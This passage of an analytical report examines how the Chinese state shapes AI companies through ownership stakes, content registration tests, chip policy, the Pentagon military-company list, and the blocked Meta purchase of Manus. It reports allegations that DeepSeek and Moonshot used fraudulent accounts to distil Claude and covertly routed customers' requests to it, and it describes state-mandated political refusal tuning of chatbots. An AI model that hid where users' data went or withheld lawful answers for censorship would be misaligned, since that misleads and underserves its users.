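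Ping An says it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions, which Cheng and Lim take as a sign of the committee's influence. But the statement covers every member's suggestions, not just those of the state's representative, and the company may have adopted them all because the members agreed. Neither example includes a dispute in which the state's representative wanted something that management opposed. The paper is also inconsistent about who controls the two companies. A footnote describes iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders, while the main text calls the state a non-controlling shareholder in both.

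Cheng and Lim's evidence on regulation is stronger, because it includes cases in which officials let companies operate before national rules existed. In 2022 the city of Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on liability for their accidents. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Shenzhen let the delivery company Meituan begin commercial drone trials in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator approved the service. Local officials wanted investment and promotion, and the companies wanted an early start.

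Local governments also pay companies to follow national priorities. Shenzhen, for instance, set aside up to RMB 500 million (about $69 million) a year for AI research and model training. Company founders, in turn, lobby the government. In 2022 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to call for rules that would help self-driving cars reach the market. When the state buys from AI companies, it limits what they may do with government data, so many rely on public, synthetic or privately collected data instead. Cheng and Lim cite this as evidence against the common belief that Chinese AI companies thrive on unlimited access to state records.

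In these cases, officials and companies bargained but mostly wanted the same things, so the cases don't show what happens when the two sides disagree. Public documents also cannot capture every form of state influence.

### Golden shares and party organisations

Cheng and Lim's ownership figures cover each group's listed parent where there is one. They would not include a small state holding in a subsidiary, which is where the state usually takes a golden share. The Communist Party proposed such "special management shares" in 2013 for state-owned media companies that were being restructured, and officials later extended the idea to private internet companies. The stake is often just 1 percent, but it can carry a veto over matters such as investments and senior appointments. Cheng and Lim's table records no state equity in Tencent or Alibaba, but a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration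 of China, the internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of both.

The best-known golden share is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021, a company owned by three state entities, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, Reuters reported that August. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, a former official of the regulator. The subsidiary held licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. ByteDance has said the arrangement was necessary for its Chinese news licences and does not affect TikTok abroad.

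In January 2023, the Financial Times reported that the regulator's fund had taken 1 percent of a Guangzhou subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business, which includes the video site Youku and the browser company UCWeb. Company records also listed a new director with the same name as an official at the regulator.

One seat out of three gives an official regular access to information and a chance to object early, but not a majority, so the official's power depends heavily on any veto rights in the subsidiary's charter. Both stakes are in media businesses, where the government's main concern is what people read and watch. There appears to be no public record of either director blocking a decision about an AI model or being outvoted on one.

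The Communist Party can have an organisation inside a company without owning any shares in it. The party's constitution requires a workplace with three or more party members to form a party organisation, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, this organisation discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, its formal role is to promote party policy and oversee compliance with the law, and it has no general right to overrule the board. Few of the private companies in Lin and Milhaupt's study of company charters had given the party organisation a written role.

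ByteDance had a party committee before it had a state shareholder. In April 2018 regulators ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day, promising to strengthen party work inside the company and to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The regulator's power over ByteDance's apps is enough to explain why the state prevailed, and Zhang offered the party committee a larger role only afterwards.

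In 2019 the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to work with 100 local companies, including Alibaba. The city said the officials would relay information and help with practical problems, and would not interfere in operations.

These examples don't show how much influence a golden share or a party organisation adds, because a regulator can usually shut down the same company's products anyway. A golden share may let officials influence a decision earlier and more quietly than they could with a formal order.

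### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Cheng and Lim suggest that low state ownership helps Chinese AI companies avoid American sanctions and suspicion. But the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" includes five of the ten groups in which the two scholars found no state equity: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and the facial recognition company SenseTime.

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year. To be listed, a company must do business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), it must also either have sufficient ties to the Chinese military and certain related bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor", a civilian company that supports China's defence industry.

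According to CSET, the original law covered companies that the Chinese military owned or controlled, or that acted on its behalf. In 2024 Congress widened the second route to include companies "affiliated with" SASAC or the military, a much looser test than ownership or control. It also added companies that Beijing has named a "Single Champion", an official title for leading manufacturers. Judge Garcia (2026) describes both changes in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*.

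The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. In the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the name. Each entry describes the company as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and as a contributor because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates the technology sector. The notice does not claim that the state owns shares in either company, and it does not mention the golden share in Alibaba's media business. Tencent's entry is a single line about an indirect affiliation with the military.

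A listing restricts Pentagon contracting but does not ban ordinary trade with the company. The Pentagon may no longer buy directly from listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their products through contractors. It also may not hire contractors whose lobbyists work for a listed company. Supporters value the list partly as a public signal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called it "a warning to American businesses", as FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) reports.

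Alibaba sued the Pentagon within weeks. It said that it had an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. It added that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the industry ministry's rules. ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) quotes the company's petition: "A regulator is not an affiliate." Baidu also rejected its listing as baseless, according to *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

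Alibaba's argument about the ministry is persuasive if regulation is the only link, since a test that every company in China meets cannot identify military suppliers. But the Pentagon may have other, classified evidence, which the law lets it show to a judge without showing the company. No court has yet decided whether Alibaba belongs on the list. On 26 October a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from denying contracts to companies for dealing with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*), but Alibaba remained on the list.

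In another case, the Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, partly because it misread an ownership figure. It believed that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32 percent of WuXi's shares. In August a federal judge found this "flat-out wrong", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). An AVIC fund had put 5.32 percent of its own portfolio into WuXi, an investment worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of WuXi's equity. The judge suspended the listing but left the Pentagon free to list WuXi again on accurate grounds.

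A week later, an appeals court was less sceptical of the Pentagon's evidence and rejected most of the drone maker DJI's challenge to its own listing. The Pentagon had pointed to DJI's recognition as a national technology centre, a status shared by 1,636 centres that brought tax breaks and subsidies. DJI said it had never received any help through this status, but the court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the unclassified evidence did not support a separate finding that DJI contributed to China's defence industry.

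None of WireScreen's five companies is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. RNA Media's *Expand List Of Chinese Military Companies, Add Xiaomi, DeepSeek* reports that nine Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek. The 1.3 percent interest in Moonshot traced to SASAC is more than a thousand times the AVIC fund's actual share of WuXi. The requirement that a company operate in the United States may explain some omissions, but the Pentagon has not published its reasons for leaving companies out.

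## How Chinese authorities direct DeepSeek and similar companies

Only one outside investor has a vote at DeepSeek, and it cannot outvote the founder, so officials who want something from the company mostly have to use means other than shareholder votes. Some of these are public, such as China's detailed published rules on what a chatbot may tell its users. Most of what outsiders know about official pressure over chips and investors comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

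### Registration and the content test

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not laboratories that only use their models internally. They forbid output that incites subversion, harms national unity, or is pornographic or discriminatory, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include nearly every general-purpose chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register.

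China's internet regulator and its provincial offices run the registration process for AI models. A company first tests its own model, then sends the provincial office the results, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. Officials then test the model themselves by asking it questions. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes audits by specialised teams that concentrated on politically sensitive queries. The national regulator makes the final decision. An app that only calls another company's registered model needs a simpler local registration.

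By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full process and 955 apps had completed the simpler one, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). More services now complete the full process each year, which may mean it has sped up. The regulator registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

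The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets thresholds for training data and model answers. Before collecting training data from a website or other source, a company must check a sample of it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. Once the model is trained, at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting registration, so a company that ignores it would probably struggle to get its service approved.

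A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics. The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published an earlier version in 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It required a company to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which included questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Engineers therefore have to train a model to answer such questions acceptably. This gives the state some power to direct the company's work as well as to stop a launch, though only over what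 the model tells its users.

Regulators also intervene after launch. In December 2025, officials in Chongqing penalised the operator of a chatbot that had produced prohibited material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). A national campaign that began in April 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents in its first stage. In Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, the regulator organised corrections to how companies' models screen content and to the safety of their training data. According to the official account of the campaign, reproduced by the law firm Merits & Tree, DeepSeek also added anomaly-detection software to its data collection and preparation. It is unclear from the account whether officials asked for this software or DeepSeek had already planned it.

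### What political refusals reveal

Researchers can see the effect of the content rules by asking Chinese and foreign models the same questions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many Communist Party narratives that the centre considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. The centre ran the published DeepSeek models on its own servers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result. But the centre belongs to a rival government, which decided which narratives counted as misleading.

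*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, an academic study by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026), gives more independent evidence. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question many times because a model's answers can vary.

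DeepSeek refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were generally shorter and less accurate. They refused more often than the American models even when the questions were in English, so Pan and Xu think developers' deliberate choices probably matter more than training data from a censored Chinese internet. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the exact rates may have changed.

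The refusals are good evidence that DeepSeek complies with China's content law, but they are weak evidence about who directs its research. Every public chatbot in China has to pass the same tests. A company could choose its own research topics, training methods, release dates and customers, and its model would still refuse the same questions. Showing that the state directs research would require a case in which officials chose or cancelled a project, or changed how a company trained its model for reasons other than content.

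The content rules apply only to services for people in mainland China, but they have some effect abroad. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so anyone who downloads them gets the political training too. This effect is easy to reverse. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released "R1 1776", a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer questions that the original avoided.

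### Chips from Huawei and Nvidia

Pressure over chips comes closer to directing research, because the choice of chip affects how engineers write software and how large a model they can train. DeepSeek built its reputation using Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead after the success of R1 that January.

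DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to its office to help. The problems contributed to a delay in the model's release, which DeepSeek had planned for May. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Running a model is easier than training one, because in training thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can spoil the whole run.

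If this account is right, officials were able to make DeepSeek try Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, lost several months and had to delay its next model. There is no public sign that officials punished DeepSeek for returning to Nvidia. They may have accepted that the company had no good alternative.

Officials have been more effective at stopping companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip, according to the Financial Times. Two months later Reuters reported that the government had barred foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. A private company could still use Nvidia's chips in its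 own data centre if it could get them.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy some, as it had for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek therefore needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments to buy the chips. Beijing could use its approval to reward cooperative companies or to require buyers to purchase Chinese chips as well, but the final conditions were not public at the time.

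American officials told Reuters in early 2026 that DeepSeek had already used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, according to LatestLY. American rules prohibit selling these chips to China. If the officials are right, DeepSeek was willing to break American law to get Nvidia's best chips while Beijing was promoting Huawei's. That would suggest independence from Beijing, unless Chinese officials knew about the chips and tolerated them.

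By July 2026 DeepSeek had reportedly begun developing its own chip for running models, according to Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group. The group says the chip is meant to reduce DeepSeek's reliance on both Nvidia and Huawei. This fits Beijing's broad aim of making China self-sufficient in chips, but not the request that DeepSeek use Huawei's. No public order appears to require private developers to train their models on Chinese chips.

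### Investors and stock market listings

Singer and Sheehan write that authorities in Zhejiang also reportedly screen potential investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders, and have told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. The screening may have had little effect on DeepSeek at first, since it took no outside investment until 2026. The ban on recruiters probably suited the company, because rivals were trying to hire its engineers. The same officials also reportedly limited some employees' travel, which the employees had more reason to resent.

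Part of Moonshot's corporate structure is overseas, and China's securities regulator has signalled that it is less likely to approve listings by companies built this way. Yang and Osawa report in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that Moonshot is therefore considering incorporating in China. The regulator doesn't need to order the change, because Moonshot's investors will want to sell their shares one day and might have to wait much longer if the founder refused to restructure.

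### The inquiry into the use of Claude

In September 2026, the interests of the Chinese state and two of its leading AI companies openly conflicted. On 10 September, Anthropic (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of "illicit distillation", which means secretly collecting answers from its Claude models to train their own models. It alleged that two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had also forwarded some customers' requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

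According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, but this total covers DeepSeek's whole distillation campaign, not only forwarded requests.

Some of the requests forwarded to Anthropic contained information that Beijing would not want an American company to see. One Moonshot user, probably affiliated with China's military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Other requests came from engineers working for a city police force, who used DeepSeek to build a system that checked people's movements against police records.

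On 22 September, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating the two companies. The regulator had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic named but quickly focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Stan's (2026) *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik relayed. The officials feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data and broken China's data security rules.

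When the story was published, the regulator had not decided on a penalty and neither company had commented publicly. The story relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But the regulator evidently considered the accusation plausible enough to send officials to both companies' offices within two weeks. It can order a product off the market without going to court, so both companies had good reason to cooperate.

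The inquiry is evidence against the idea that Beijing closely supervises its AI companies. If officials had known where DeepSeek and Moonshot were sending police and military data, they would presumably have stopped the transfers before an American competitor made them public. The two companies seem to have put better answers and a supply of training data ahead of an obvious state security interest.

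American security agencies had given a different impression in a joint statement two days before Anthropic's report. They accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Sputnik reported that the agencies also said the Chinese government might have known. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called the accusations false and attributed China's progress in AI to its own efforts and open cooperation.

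Beijing may have known that Chinese companies were copying American models, but not that they were sending Chinese users' data abroad to do it. The regulator's choice of targets fits this explanation and suggests that it was more concerned about data leaving China than about the copying. Alibaba was not the focus of the inquiry, even though Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it, far more than to any other company. Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests.

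### The allegation that DeepSeek helps China's military

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had helped China's military and intelligence services. The official said that more than 150 procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek, and that the company had provided technology services to military research institutions. According to the official, this help went beyond letting the military use models that anyone can download. The official also accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips.

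Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions. Nvidia disputed part of the allegation about chips, saying its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips.

The procurement records are weak evidence that DeepSeek itself works with the military, because its models are open and a military supplier can install one without the company's help or knowledge. In February 2025, for example, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology, but this alone doesn't show that DeepSeek worked on it. A contract, a payment or a record of DeepSeek's engineers working at a military institute would be much stronger evidence, but none is public.

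Security researchers had earlier found some evidence of a link to the state. The login page of DeepSeek's website contained hidden code that could send some users' login information to China Mobile, a state-owned operator barred from the US market (Fortune, 2025). This might have an innocent explanation, since Chinese apps often use phone companies' services to verify their users. The finding concerns customers' data and does not bear directly on the claim about military work.

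### How companies influence the rules

In a study summarised in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, Xuechen Chen of Northeastern University London and Lu Xu of Lancaster University argue that regulators, companies and society together produce the controls on Chinese AI models. Companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek help shape the limits on their products through self-regulation and commercial strategy. As they expand abroad, customers' expectations and cultural norms give them further reasons to moderate content. Chen calls the idea that Beijing alone drives the system a "stereotypical narrative".

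The history of the 2023 rules supports this argument. The regulator's first draft, published that April, would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer could have done. Chinese scholars published criticisms and proposed changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied more quietly. The final version, published in July, required companies only to take effective steps to improve data quality, and it exempted models that the public cannot use. Its second signatory was China's economic planning agency, which had more interest in growth than in censorship.

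Companies also helped write the technical standard that regulators now use to judge their models. Its official drafters include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard requires 90 percent of answers to be acceptable, rather than all of them, which is a target engineers can meet.

Chen and Xu's argument is strongest where companies and officials want similar things. An app for families, for example, would need to keep pornography away from children even if the law didn't require it. But customers in Brazil or Germany have little apparent reason to want a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, so commercial motives don't explain the political refusals well. Companies can influence how regulators measure compliance, but they aren't free to ignore the rules. Baidu and the scholars won real concessions in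 2023, yet regulators kept the ban on subversive content.

China also has many developers, most of which the state did not create. *China's AI Policies*, a draft report by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, counts 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on the website Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count leaves out American companies that keep their largest models closed, and it doesn't distinguish private companies from other organisations. The report describes a Chinese state that coordinates competing companies and invests in some of them, but does not run AI development itself. Competition may weaken each company's position, because officials who meet resistance from one developer can support another.

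Singer and Sheehan think the balance between companies and officials shifts with the leadership's confidence. Between 2017 and early 2020, Beijing promoted AI with few restrictions because it wanted to catch up. Once it thought China had largely caught up, and with the economy strong enough to absorb the damage, it cracked down on technology companies. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind again, just as its economy was struggling. Officials loosened their approach, and the softer rules of 2023 were one result.

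DeepSeek's success in 2025 made the next phase harder to predict. The leadership had regained confidence in Chinese technology, which in the past had led to tighter control, but the economy was still weak, which had led to looser control. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening, especially in the treatment of DeepSeek. The campaign against AI products and the Claude inquiry in 2026 also suggest tightening, but the regulator has kept registering new services at a faster rate.

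Until 2025, many Chinese developers could largely choose how to handle the risks of their most advanced models, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release. Companies could lose some of this freedom without any new law. Singer and Sheehan expect them to become more hesitant to depart from what they believe the party wants, even where it has issued no rule.

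## Manus, which moved to Singapore and was still stopped from selling to Meta

DeepSeek and Moonshot have their staff and offices in China, where officials can visit them. Manus had already left the country when Meta bought it in December 2025, but Beijing still made Meta give it up. Manus sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little prompting. It built the agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was not a frontier AI company. But the rules Beijing used could apply equally to a company that trains its own models.

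### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong's start-up, Butterfly Effect, set up its Beijing company in April 2022 and a Singapore company around 2023. Engineers in Beijing developed the early version of Manus, according to Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. Manus launched in March 2025. That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round and took a seat on the board. Press reports put the company's value at about $500 million.

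The US government was the first to take an interest. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI companies, and Semafor reported that May that the Treasury was asking Benchmark about its investment in Manus. In July, Manus announced that it had moved its office from Beijing to Singapore, which Fortune (2026) describes as a popular destination for Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from China. Chinese media reported that about 40 of its 120 employees in China moved and that most of the others lost their jobs. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

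On 29 December 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would continue to operate from Singapore. Neither company disclosed the price, which The Wall Street Journal put at more than $2 billion and Axios at about $2.5 billion. Manus's early backers reportedly included Tencent and the investment firms HSG and ZhenFund, but a Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" after the sale. Manus would also end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025).

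### The investigation and the order

On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would review the purchase with other departments. Its spokesman, He Yadong, cited the laws on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. The Financial Times had reported that the ministry was examining whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, a commentary that translated the statement, said China might choose not to penalise Manus because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

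In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Afterwards, officials told the two co-founders that they could travel within China but could not leave during the review. This account comes from unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times, as summarized by Reuters in The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*.

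The Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, which is an official order that stops a person from leaving a country. China's foreign ministry said it had no information, according to Caixin Global's *China says it has no information on reported exit ban* (2026), and the commerce ministry later gave a similar answer. Advice from the NDRC might have felt much like an order to two people whose company it was investigating, but unlike a formal order, informal advice leaves them no document to challenge.

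The NDRC published the decision on 27 April. Its security review office prohibited foreign investment in what it called the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence notice did not name Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* points out, and gave no reasons.

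That sentence is the only order in the case that the Chinese government has made public. The commerce ministry's review is also official, but the ministry has published no findings. Press reports are the source for the travel restrictions on the founders and for the suggestion that investigators also looked into taxes and currency movements.

### Undoing the sale

Meta had completed the purchase in late December, according to Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), and had since integrated Manus's operations into its own. At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, a separation that The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) calls a firewall.

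Later that month, The Information reported that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion (cited in The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). Tencent was in talks to take the largest stake (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*, 2026). If the buyback went ahead on these terms, Meta recovered most of its money and Tencent, a Chinese company, became Manus' largest shareholder, even though the sale to Meta was meant to end Chinese ownership.

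Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced on 11 August that the company would soon be independent again. Manus would delete data that some users had created since 29 December, to comply with rules in unnamed "specific jurisdictions". Those users would lose access to their accounts for two days, after which they could restore their own backups. Manus did not say who its new owners were. By 3 September it had resumed independent operations under its original founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

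The lawyer writing for Chambers doubts that anyone can fully reverse a purchase like this. The buyer can return the shares to their former owners, but it is much harder to confirm that it has deleted all the data it received, or to separate merged teams and systems. Meta's engineers also cannot forget what they learned about Manus's technology in the five months before the firewall.

### The legal grounds

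China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Under more detailed rules in force since January 2021, a foreign investor must notify the government before taking control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including key technologies and important internet products. As the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal*, an investor can have control without owning most of the shares if it has material influence over the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

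Officials then have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, it must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. The law makes the decision final, so the parties cannot challenge it in court or ask the government to reconsider it.

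These rules clearly let officials undo a completed purchase, but it is less clear why they covered an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. Chambers points to the word "project" in the decision, which may mean that officials were reviewing the whole business, including the technology and team that had come from Beijing, and not just the Singapore company's shares. Zhou also thinks that officials looked at the substance of the business rather than its legal form, and still regarded Manus as essentially Chinese.

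Both lawyers are inferring the government's reasoning from a single sentence. If they are right, a company's history can keep it under Chinese jurisdiction even after it has moved its headquarters and most of its staff abroad. Neither lawyer can say when that jurisdiction would end. It presumably wouldn't cover a founder who left China ten years ago and hired a new team abroad, but Manus had moved only months before the sale.

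Export controls were the more obvious legal ground for stopping the sale, because Manus had moved technology developed in Beijing to Singapore. But China's list of restricted technologies covers only some AI. The entry that Chambers examines covers speech technology and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, and public information doesn't show whether Manus's software falls under it. Even if officials had proved a breach, they might only have been able to punish the transfer of technology, whereas the investment rules let them cancel the sale.

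Chambers also argues that the order probably did not take the companies by surprise, since the rules let parties consult officials, answer questions and change their plans during a review. The March meeting is consistent with this. But the NDRC has not disclosed whether it offered Meta any conditions, so it is unclear whether Meta could have kept Manus by accepting them.

### Why Meta complied

The order had no direct legal force in the United States or Singapore. Meta had said in March that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", but there is no public sign that it contested the order, and it has not explained publicly why it complied.

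The reported travel restrictions are probably part of the explanation. The founder of Osier, the hypothetical company in Singapore, could stop a sale by withholding votes, but Xiao and Ji no longer could because the sale of Manus had already closed. However, Meta had bought Manus partly for its technical talent, and it would have struggled to use a chief executive and a chief scientist who could not leave China. The two men also had a strong personal interest in ending the dispute.

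Beijing could also pressure others involved in the sale. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund do much of their business in China, so they had reason to help reverse the sale if officials wanted them to. Many of Manus's employees probably had relatives there. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue, but there appears to be no public report that officials threatened that business. It is also unclear what assets Manus's Beijing company still had that officials could seize.

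The Chinese state therefore prevailed, and no court could review its decision. The decision did mostly indirect harm, by leaving founders and foreign investors to wonder whether they could ever sell an AI company founded in China to an American buyer. Chinese officials and media tried to reassure them. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’* quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment." Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a commentary titled *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*.

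Both assurances are compatible with the Manus order, because moving abroad or selling a minority stake to foreigners is different from selling a whole company to a large American technology company. But Beijing did not specify in the order which of these features made the deal unacceptable, so founders still have to guess what it would allow.

### Travel limits for AI staff and their families

Officials were already watching AI executives' travel before the Manus case. In early 2025, they told executives going abroad to report their plans in advance and, after returning, to describe whom they had met, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Taipei Times (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February. The founder of another large AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing.

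In May 2026, a month after the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that China was requiring leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. State-owned companies and government bodies have long controlled their senior employees' travel, so the report suggests that officials were extending this practice to private companies. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), the government feared that Western companies would poach its best engineers.

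No published rule appears to require this approval, but the exit rules that took effect on 15 September are public. They let officials ban people who break export-control or technology trade rules from leaving China. They also provide for exit bans on citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad. These bans last six months to three years from the person's return to China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

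China's 2012 exit and entry law already allowed the government to keep someone like Xiao in the country. It lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if the departure might endanger national security or interests. The new rules specifically mention technology, which makes the warning to engineers clearer. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said that officials could define the offences vaguely and that outsiders would understand how far the rules reach only after seeing cases. The state-run Global Times responded to such concerns by saying that the rules merely streamline existing ones.

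The only broad figures on exit bans come from Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain. It counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing them in the previous year and estimated that their use had risen tenfold in five years. These figures don't show how often exit bans affect AI companies, because Chinese courts often impose them on people who owe money, and the count does not separate debtors from engineers or executives.

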